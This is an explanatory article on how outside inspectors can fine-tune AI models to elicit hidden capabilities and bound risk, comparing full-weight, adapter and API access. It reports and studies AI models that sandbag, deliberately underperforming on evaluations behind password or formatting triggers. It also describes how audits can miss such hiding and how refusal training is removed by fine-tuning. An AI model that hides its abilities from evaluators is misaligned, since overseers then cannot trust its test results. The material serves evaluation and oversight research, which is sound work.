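# Fine-tuning a model as an outside inspector: full weights, LoRA adapters or the owner's API

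## Why an inspector fine-tunes a model, and who controls the training

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on chosen examples or rewards. Companies use it to fit a general model to a particular job. Evaluators also use it to find out whether a model has an ability that it does not show when simply asked. This is harder when the evaluator (the "inspector") works outside the organisation that built the model and holds its weights (the "owner"). The owner then decides how much of the training the inspector may carry out, which limits what the inspector can report.

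Suppose an inspector working for one government must report on whether a language model built by a company in a rival country can write a working attack on widely used server software, starting from a public description of the flaw. The inspector has put the request to the model 300 times, in many wordings, and received only refusals and code that does not run. From these answers, the inspector cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability, has it but was trained by its owner to decline such requests, needs a wording nobody has tried yet, or is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test.

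### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants.

In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies prompts together with good answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the usual loss is

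L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for all the weights. An answer token to which the model already gives a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum; one to which it gives a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum covers the answer and leaves out the prompt, which is also how the experiments in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) compute it.

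The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one per weight: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The factor η is the learning rate. If it is too small, the model barely changes over the whole run, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and can damage abilities the model had before. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and one full pass through the data is an epoch, so 2,000 examples in batches of 16, over three epochs, make 375 steps. Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs are hyperparameters, the settings of a training run. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that finding good hyperparameters takes weeks or months of testing in many cases, and they argue that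 auditors should therefore get the developer's own code and settings.

Reinforcement learning needs no example solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a grader gives each one a reward *r*, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more probable. In the simplest version, the weights move along the average of r · ∇log p_θ(y | x) over the sampled attempts. This suits the inspector in the example because a program can run each attempted attack against a test server, so nobody has to write hundreds of expert solutions. But if every attempt earns a reward of zero, the average is zero and the weights do not move. Reinforcement learning may therefore be unable to improve a model that has failed 300 times in a row until the inspector has trained it on some worked examples or found a way to reward partial progress.

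Evaluators call getting a model to show a capability it already has "elicitation". Training on worked examples can also teach the model new capabilities, so an inspector who uses enough expert solutions may end up measuring what the model learned from them. The size of the training set is a rough guide to whether this has happened. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. So few examples can hardly have taught the models the harmful material, which means most of it was presumably there already.

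### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound is a level of capability that the model has been shown to reach. One working attack, found by any method, is enough to establish it. An upper bound is a level that, according to the evidence, the model does not exceed under stated conditions. The inspector's government would need an upper bound before it could treat the model as harmless.

Some notation makes the difference plain. Let E be the set of methods that a realistic misuser could apply to the model (prompts, tools, extra training), and let s(e) be the score the model gets with method e. The capability that matters is the best of these scores:

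C = max s(e), over all e in E

Every method the inspector tries gives a score no higher than C, apart from sampling noise, so every score is a lower bound on C. To get an upper bound, the inspector needs a reason to believe that no untried method would have done much better.

Prompting alone gives no such reason. If the 300 requests were drawn at random from a pool of prompts and all failed, we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate over that pool is below 1%. This doesn't support any claim about prompts outside the pool, where the model may behave very differently. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained models to imitate a strong model when a password appeared at the beginning and end of the prompt, and a weak model otherwise. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The training also included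 wrong passwords paired with weak answers, so that near misses would not work. Someone who did not know the password could send a very large number of prompts and see only weak answers.

Casper and colleagues make the general case against black-box audits, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors rely on hunches about which ones are relevant, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers, such as a password). A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors can show that a failure exists with a finite number of queries, but without additional assumptions they cannot guarantee that none does.

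An inspector who fine-tunes the model does not need to guess the password if training can make strong answers probable on ordinary prompts. This is why Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, credit fine-tuning on custom data with a more reliable upper bound on capability. But a score after fine-tuning is still one more s(e), and a low score becomes an upper bound only with further assumptions about how well the training worked and whether it was done as the inspector asked.

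The stated conditions also determine the size of E. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target as the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort on fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation when the model runs. It concedes that a model's performance can always be improved further, and leaves open how much effort an evaluation should spend. An upper bound therefore holds only for a stated budget. Others can check and dispute a claim such as "No working attack after 2,000 examples and three epochs". The right budget depends on whom the inspector is worried about, because a criminal group with a public interface can do much less to a model than a state that has stolen the weights.

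### Three ways to divide the work

With full weight access, the inspector runs the training and can read and change every parameter. With LoRA-only (low-rank adaptation) access, the inspector can train only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model while its original weights stay frozen. In API-mediated fine-tuning, the inspector submits data and settings through the owner's programming interface, and the owner trains the model and serves the result. The table gives the typical form of each.

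| | Full weight access | LoRA-only access | API-mediated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The inspector, on its own machines or at the owner's site | Usually the owner; the inspector may hold the adapter | The owner |
| Who runs the training | The inspector | The inspector, on machines that host the frozen model | The owner |
| Who serves the trained model | The inspector | Whoever hosts the frozen model, with the adapter attached | The owner |
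| Settings the inspector controls | All of them, including the loss and which weights change | Data, learning rate, epochs, often adapter rank and loss | Data, plus whatever settings the owner exposes |
| What the inspector can observe | Every weight, gradient, activation and output | Training loss, the adapter and the outputs | The owner's progress reports and the outputs |

The middle column is the least settled of the three, because an owner who offers adapter training can choose how much of the training process the inspector sees. The arrangements can also overlap. If the owner's API trains only an adapter, the inspector works under both sets of restrictions.

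One reason for owners to prefer the right-hand column is that an inspector with deeper access could leak the model or use it for an attack. Charnock and colleagues add that even log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives its output tokens, can reveal the model's size and parts of its architecture. *Structured access* (2022) argued for keeping models on the developer's servers and giving approved researchers deeper access than ordinary users through cloud interfaces. It mentioned OpenAI's plan to let customers fine-tune GPT-3. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argues that red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, need fine-tuning to see a model's full range of capabilities. It also points out that researchers can use an interface to work with a version that lacks safety training, without receiving the weights.

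An inspector can also have full access to the weights without a copy leaving the developer's building. Casper and colleagues suggest hosting auditors in a secure room at the developer's site. They cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The agency's inspections seem a closer model than commercial audits for an inspector who answers to a foreign government.

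### Why "grey-box" and "white-box" do not settle the matter

Most writing on audits divides access into three types. Black-box access allows only queries, white-box access covers the whole system, and grey-box access is anything in between, such as a view of some internal activations or of the model's output probabilities. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats access as a continuum and lists, as an open question, which auditing methods each point along it would permit.

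Papers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs in this scheme. Casper and colleagues include it in white-box access and in "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the parameters. They exclude it from ordinary grey-box access. As an example of an algorithm that reaches a model's parameters through an interface, they cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, but they add that auditors would need something more customisable. Charnock and colleagues classify "unfiltered fine-tuning" on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers, and the 2026 paper repeats the older definition, which puts fine-tuning under white-box access, shortly before its own table departs from it.

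The disagreement matters because neither version shows who ran the training. Suppose an owner adds an option to its fine-tuning service that lets the inspector specify a loss function. Under the 2026 taxonomy, the inspector's fine-tuning changes from grey-box to white-box, even though the owner still holds the weights, runs the job and serves a model that the inspector cannot examine. Training an adapter with a custom loss also counts as white-box, although nearly all of the model's weights remain out of the inspector's reach. A report that mentions "white-box fine-tuning" therefore leaves open whether the inspector trained the model or sent a file to the owner, who trained it.

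Whether the owner filters the inspector's training examples matters more than whether the access is called grey-box or white-box. Grey-box access already requires unfiltered fine-tuning, so an owner that removes the dangerous examples does not provide even that.

### What the EU standard asks for

These levels of access have gained some practical importance in the European Union. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, has a glossary under which a measure can count as "appropriate" through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues match each of these standards to an access level.

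| Access level | Model access | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including unfiltered fine-tuning | Substantial | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box, including fine-tuning with a custom loss | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

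On this reading, the minimum includes no fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning at AL2 because companies had already let some outside evaluators do supervised fine-tuning on custom data. They place white-box access at AL3 because, to their knowledge in January 2026, no external evaluator had tried it on a closed model. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, but warn that meeting the best-practice or state-of-the-art standard does not by itself guarantee compliance.

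The Code arguably requires more than AL1. Its appendix on elicitation requires at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and sandbagging, gives fine-tuning as an example, and requires providers to match what relevant misusers could do. The same appendix applies to independent external evaluators, who are to have adequate access to follow it. An evaluator confined to prompts probably could not meet that standard where the likely misuser can fine-tune. However, the passage on access lists activations, gradients and raw outputs only "as appropriate" and does not mention fine-tuning, so an owner could defend offering less access. Charnock and colleagues accept that the text leaves room for such disagreement.

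Another clause bars providers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without express permission. This fits awkwardly with fine-tuning through the owner's API, because the inspector has to hand over the whole training set, and its examples reveal much of what the inspector is looking for.

Under the Code, the owner offers access. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand it, a power the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026,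 reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, governs how providers must grant that access. Its recitals, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, call for the Commission to specify the technical means, the components and the conditions. Under an earlier draft, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a request could include model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and access to inspect and modify. An evaluator acting for the Commission could therefore get the kind of access in any of the three columns, depending on what the request specifies.

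## What a low score after fine-tuning shows, premise by premise

Suppose the owner lets the inspector from the earlier example fine-tune the model. The model trains on 2,000 worked attacks on other flaws, and the inspector then gives it 200 attempts at the test server. None of them works. The inspector's government would like to conclude that the model cannot write such an attack. For that to follow, five things have to be true:

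1. The model that went into the training is the model of interest, for example the one the company sells.
2. The training that the inspector requested is the training that took place.
3. That training was strong enough to bring out the capability if the model had it.
4. The model under test is the one that came out of the training.
5. The test measures the capability.

Safety researchers call this an inability argument, meaning that the system is safe because it cannot do the harm in question. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy) were likely to take this form, and most of the work would be justifying the danger thresholds and showing that the capability tests are valid. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers were already relying mainly on inability arguments.

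*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, comes closest to treating the argument premise by premise. It breaks the case for fine-tuning into three claims: a model that would underperform on the test also underperforms on the training examples, the training signal penalises underperformance, and the training then removes it. All three are part of the third premise in the list, that the training was strong enough. The post is about developers who evaluate their own models, and who therefore know which model they trained, what they trained it on and which model they tested. An outside inspector may have to take the owner's word for all of that.

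### Why a high score needs less support

If one of the 200 attempts does work, the inspector has learned something alarming, even if most of the premises are false.

| Premise | One way it could fail | What a working attack would still show |
|---|---|---|
| The right model went into training | The owner supplies an older, weaker model | The owner has at least one model that can write the attack |
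| The requested training took place | The owner drops half the examples | The model can write it with less help than the inspector meant to give |
| The training was strong enough | Three epochs were too few | The model can write it even after weak training |
| The model under test is the trained one | The owner serves the untrained original | The original can write it |
| The test measures the capability | The solution is lying around on the test server | Perhaps nothing |

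Two hundred failures have no such protection. A model that can write the attack could fail every time if anything in the middle column happened, other than the leaked solution.

A bad test is the one defect that can invalidate a high score. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, fine-tuned several models on a single successful game of tic-tac-toe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of the models then scored close to 100%, but their opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by replaying the game it had seen. The same test could also give a misleadingly low score. The researchers left out two models because time-outs made the runs very long or changed the scores from one machine to another.

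### Whether the training was strong enough

An inspector can't use the model under inspection to check how strong the training is, because that model's real ability is in doubt. Researchers can instead test the training on a model in which they have hidden a capability themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues, introduced this method, using models that gave strong answers only when the prompt contained a password.

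They distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well on inputs that are representative of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so without supplying the ability itself. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. A password-locked model possesses the capabilities that its password unlocks. The researchers can measure its performance with the password, then fine-tune it without the password and see how close it comes to that performance.

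They did this on five tasks: writing code, solving math problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions, explaining the mistake in a program, and a toy task in which the model applies a chain of simple functions to some numbers. Except in the toy task, the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and without the password they imitated weaker models, most of which had 1 billion parameters.

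Fine-tuning recovered the hidden performance from little data. When the answer was a long text, training repeatedly on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a bare answer letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. On the faulty programs, training on reference explanations raised the score quickly, but it levelled off well below the password score. Training on demonstrations written by the strong model closed that gap, but an inspector looking for a hidden capability won't have any.

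Demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. A model trained on one branch or difficulty level of mathematics fully recovered its ability on the others, and training on some exam subjects helped with others to varying degrees. When coding and mathematics were both locked in the same model, examples of one helped with the other, even if each had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their password score, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Human demonstrations can fall short because, as Redwood Research observes, a model may do worse by copying people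 than by working in its own way. On one set of research tasks it cites, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An inspector's experts can partly make up for this by spending a week on an example that the model would produce in minutes, but this stops working once the model is far better than they are.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations but was less dependable. In the version that Greenblatt and colleagues describe as expert iteration, the model writes many answers, trains on the best, and repeats. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability when the locked model initially got at least some answers right. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that hardly ever found a correct solution. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform deliberately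 and found that reinforcement learning failed to recover the capability, while supervised fine-tuning recovered it quickly.

These results might only show that a lock added by fine-tuning is shallow, so more fine-tuning can remove it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on the toy task with very small models, some of which had the lock from the start of their training. Those models needed 2 to 4 times more data than the others to unlock to the same degree, but they did unlock, and the amounts of data were still small. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model of 18 million parameters composing toy functions is very different from a commercial model writing attacks.

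Supervised fine-tuning has remained the standard method in later work. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built locks that were harder to break. Fine-tuning still opened them, but steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a fixed direction, failed. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared their own method with fine-tuning on eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their method moves one internal coordinate towards the value it has when the model answers honestly. It recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

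They observed that performance stayed at the sandbagged level until the coordinate crossed a threshold, and then the lock opened. If fine-tuning opens locks in a similar way, training that is slightly too weak might leave the score unchanged, and an inspector would see no partial gain to indicate that more training would help.

The researchers in these experiments installed every hidden capability deliberately, with a simple rule for when to show it. A capability that a model hides without having been trained to may be harder to reach. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to imitate a developer who tries to defeat the auditor's training. They mention that such a developer might use "self-destructing" models, which are designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. As Redwood Research notes, a stress test can only confirm the recovery of a capability that the researchers already know how to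 elicit. Locked models therefore cannot simulate abilities that nobody can elicit by any means.

### When the training examples miss the task

The experiments above tested fine-tuning on models that the experimenters knew were locked. Auditors don't know whether a model is locked, and a study by the UK AI Security Institute tested how well they do without that knowledge. Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which a red team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which ones and on which tests. The blue team didn't know how the models had been made, but it could compare them with one weak model that it knew was honest.

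Both sandbaggers started as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and both imitated an 8-billion-parameter one unless the prompt contained the right trigger. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises. These are security puzzles in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. Oak's trigger was a two-space indent in the description of the tools, instead of the usual four. The red team also gave two of the three honest models odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden switches of language, to make them look suspicious.

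In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train anything. After 160 hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three honest models and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy.

The second phase lasted 80 hours and allowed fine-tuning. The blue team trained models on a single correct demonstration of a test and looked for a jump in the score. Cedar's score jumped on test after test, and the team caught it. One honest model's score barely moved, and the team withdrew its accusation against that model. But the team finished with only two of the five models right, because it changed its mind about Oak, the one model it had got right before.

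The team cleared Oak, which was sandbagging, because its score stayed low after fine-tuning. The team had run out of time to train Oak on the capture-the-flag exercises, so it trained Oak on reasoning and coding questions and checked whether its capture-the-flag score went up. When the score didn't rise, the team lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging on those exercises from 75% to 45%. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration of the right kind, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

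This seems to contradict the earlier finding that demonstrations in one domain unlock others. The results probably differ because Greenblatt's models were underperforming on the very examples they trained on, so training corrected that and the correction spread, whereas Oak was already trying on the reasoning and coding questions. Training changes behaviour that raises the loss, and Oak's capture-the-flag behaviour didn't raise the loss on those examples. Redwood Research had described a similar problem, in which a developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests on the other five, but the model sandbags on only one task, which happens to be in the test half.

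The inspector with 2,000 attacks on other flaws could make the same mistake. If the model holds back only on this server software, training on those attacks may not affect that behaviour. Examples of the exact task would be much better, but they may be scarce, and an inspector who already had plenty would need the test less.

A more general remedy also failed. The blue team tried training the models to comply with harmful requests, which had revealed hidden capabilities in earlier studies. The sandbagging models' refusals dropped almost to zero, but the training recovered none of their hidden performance, and most scores got worse.

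Detecting sandbagging was harder than removing it. One demonstration of the right task always brought out the ability that sandbaggers were hiding, but honest models sometimes improved too. One honest model gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained as much on reasoning questions. A jump in the score therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An inspector who only needs an upper bound can tolerate this, because the bound requires removing the underperformance but doesn't require detecting it.

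Taylor and colleagues caution that their results can't be used to estimate how often auditors would succeed, because there was only one blue team and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. They also warn that it may be easier to elicit hidden capabilities from password-locked models than from real sandbaggers.

### Eliciting and teaching

Training raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by about 35 points, but Oak's own trigger raised it by only 13. If the blue team had run this training during the game, it would have correctly accused Oak but overestimated how much Oak was hiding. Some of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock. Perhaps the demonstration taught Oak a better way of working, or brought out ability that the original model had never shown either.

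The difference between eliciting and teaching is easy to state and hard to see from scores. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that both kinds of model can improve with more data. They propose to measure how much the model had to absorb from the examples:

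EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the *i*-th training example just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. With base-2 logarithms, a loss is the number of bits needed to spell out the right answer to someone who has the model's predictions. The sum, called excess description length, measures how many bits of useful structure the model learned from the data.

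In a made-up example, the finished model has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that had the capability all along might have a loss of 9 bits on the first example, 2 on the second and 1 from then on, so its excess description length is 8 + 1 = 9 bits. A model that has to learn the task from scratch might average 4 bits over 1,000 examples, so its excess description length is (4 − 1) × 1,000 = 3,000 bits.

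Experiments support this contrast. In *Bits That Count*, which used this measure on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands recovered 95%.

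Fine-tuning can teach a model an ability as well as reveal one it already had, and how much this matters depends on the inspector's claim. An inspector who wants to accuse an owner of concealing an ability has to rule out that the training taught it, and a slow climb over thousands of examples would be poor evidence for the accusation. If the feared misuser could run the same training, it makes little difference where the ability came from. Teaching also makes a low score stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a model that still fails after expert lessons is further from it than one that merely failed to reveal it. It is harder to tell why a score stayed low, since scores can stay flat both when a model lacks the capability and when the training never reached a capability the model has.

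### Fine-tuning as an estimate of what untried prompts could do

Researchers can use password-locked models to test whether fine-tuning finds a capability they have hidden. An inspector also wants to know whether the fine-tuned model scores at least as high as the original model could with any prompt, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence on this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

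The researchers tested 65 versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all of which had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. Eight unlearning methods produced eight versions each, saved at different stages, and the 65th came from an earlier study. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five methods that work through the prompt and six that alter the model's weights or internal activity, and scored each attempt on a multiple-choice test.

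Two of the six methods fine-tuned the model on biology texts, one changing all the weights and the other using a LoRA adapter. The better of the two did at least as well as the best of the five prompt methods on 64 of the 65 versions. To imitate unforeseen prompts, the researchers also used private methods from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 versions. In a parallel experiment on nine ready-made models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting.

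Fine-tuning therefore gives a conservative estimate in most cases, and there is some reason to think the result would extend to other prompts. The success of all eleven methods largely varied together, with three underlying dimensions accounting for 89% of the variation, so the methods may well exploit related weaknesses.

I'd be wary of turning 64 out of 65 into a probability.

The versions in this count are closely related. They all descend from the same original model, and eight stages of the same unlearning run are hardly independent trials. The figure also uses the better of two training runs, which did well on different models, so an inspector who can run only one gets a weaker estimate. On the five versions where the private prompts scored higher, a fine-tuned score would have been too low to serve as an upper bound. Recalling facts for a multiple-choice test is also much simpler than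 carrying out a working attack.

### What a low score does to the odds

Some stipulated numbers show how the premises combine. Before the test, the inspector puts the probability that the model has the capability and hides it at 30%, and the probability that it lacks the capability at 70%. If the owner runs the training honestly, a model with the hidden capability still scores low 5% of the time, because the training sometimes isn't strong enough. A model without it scores low 95% of the time; the other 5% covers teaching and flaws in the test. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden capability after a low score is

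(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.680 ≈ 2.2%

So an honest low score takes the inspector from 30% to about 2%, which is a good return on one test.

Suppose an owner with something to hide neutralises the training with probability *q*, while an owner with nothing to hide leaves it alone. The first owner could drop the examples, supply a weaker model or serve the untrained original. In each case, the model scores low 95% of the time, as often as one without the capability. A model with the hidden capability then scores low with probability 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*).

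| Probability that an owner with something to hide neutralises the training | Probability of a low score if the capability is hidden | Probability of a hidden capability after a low score | The same after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2.2% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 23% | 9.4% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 18.4% | 81.1% |
| 100% | 95% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

After a low score, a hidden capability is more than four times as likely if there is a one-in-five chance of interference than if there is none. A high score is still almost as informative. In the last row, the test provides no information, so the inspector's estimate stays at the initial 30%.

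Better training can't fix this. With a 20% chance of interference, the probability of a hidden capability after a low score only falls from 9.4% to 7.9%, even if training without interference never misses one. Repeating the test doesn't help much either. Without interference, a second low score lowers the probability from 2.2% to about 0.1% if the errors are independent. But an owner who neutralised the first run would presumably neutralise the second, and with a 20% chance of that, the probability is still 8.0% after two low scores.

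## What full weight access allows, and what it leaves uncertain

The owner has fewer ways to neutralise the training when the inspector holds the weights. Once the owner hands over the files, the inspector chooses the examples, runs the training and tests the result. The owner can no longer drop half the examples or serve the untrained original, though it can still hand over the wrong files. In the numerical example above, if this cuts the chance of interference from 20% to 5%, the probability of a hidden capability after a low score falls from 9.4% to 4.1%.

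### What the inspector gains

Full weight access makes two of the five premises easy to check. One is that the requested training took place. The inspector can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see that they changed, and watch the loss fall on examples kept out of the training. The other is that the tested model is the one the training produced. The inspector can confirm this with a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, which changes if any part of the file does.

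Most of the other gains from full weight access come from stronger training. The inspector can change every parameter and use any loss or optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). It can also run reinforcement learning on its own test server, with rewards it designs itself. If the model never completes an attack, the inspector can give partial rewards, such as 0.2 for crashing the server and 0.5 for gaining control of its memory, so that training can still reinforce partial progress.

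The inspector can save the model every hundred training steps and test each saved version, or checkpoint, because an ability may rise and then fall during training. But the best checkpoint's score tends to overstate its true success rate. If 30 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 10%, and each gets 100 attempts, the best will score about 16% by luck. An overestimate is acceptable for an upper bound, but an inspector who wants an accurate figure should choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

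Repeated runs with different settings also help, since one training method can miss what another finds. The inspector can build a positive control from the model under inspection by hiding an ordinary skill behind a password and checking that the inspector's fine-tuning recovers it.

The inspector's examples also stay private, so the owner can't prepare the model for the attack the inspector has in mind.

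### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI ran a detailed test of this kind on its own model in 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good reinforcement learning software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI both owned and tested the model, so there was no doubt about who had trained what. The team spent most of its effort on making the training strong.

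They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without weakening its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and internal biology questions, along with laboratory protocols that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors into. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a computer terminal. They blocked websites that contained solutions and used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training.

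After the biology training, the model passed the expert baseline of 20% on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The original model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The trained model was still below expert level at finding faults in protocols, despite the targeted data. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3.

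The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Training on successful solutions from a stronger model, or letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. But a sandbagging model might also abandon promising approaches, so an inspector who distrusted the developer would want a positive control before accepting this explanation.

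According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, that label means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The conclusion relies on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would add little risk, because other open-weight models already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. Those models had not received the malicious training, so the comparison probably understated what they could do. This strengthens the conclusion about added risk, but doesn't make the estimate of the model's own maximum capability any more certain.

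Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. Their training data covered cryptography puzzles well, for example, but included no real-world vulnerabilities still unknown to the software's makers. The tools were basic, and the team did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

### What outside reviewers could check

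METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and published its account in October 2025. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight, probably because METR considered a recommendation on risk thresholds only partly addressed.

OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of the advice. METR wanted training data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors. It also corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance.

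METR did not train or run the model. At first it saw a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed one reference to an earlier draft.

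The most serious gap was the meaning of "High". OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them, so readers can learn that the model stayed below the thresholds but not what they are. Better access to the weights would not have revealed them.

### How far a training budget reaches

The inspector's run on 2,000 examples takes 375 steps. Whether this is a lot depends on why the model scores low. Several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after a model's main training, but if the model was never trained on the relevant knowledge, raising its score can take many more.

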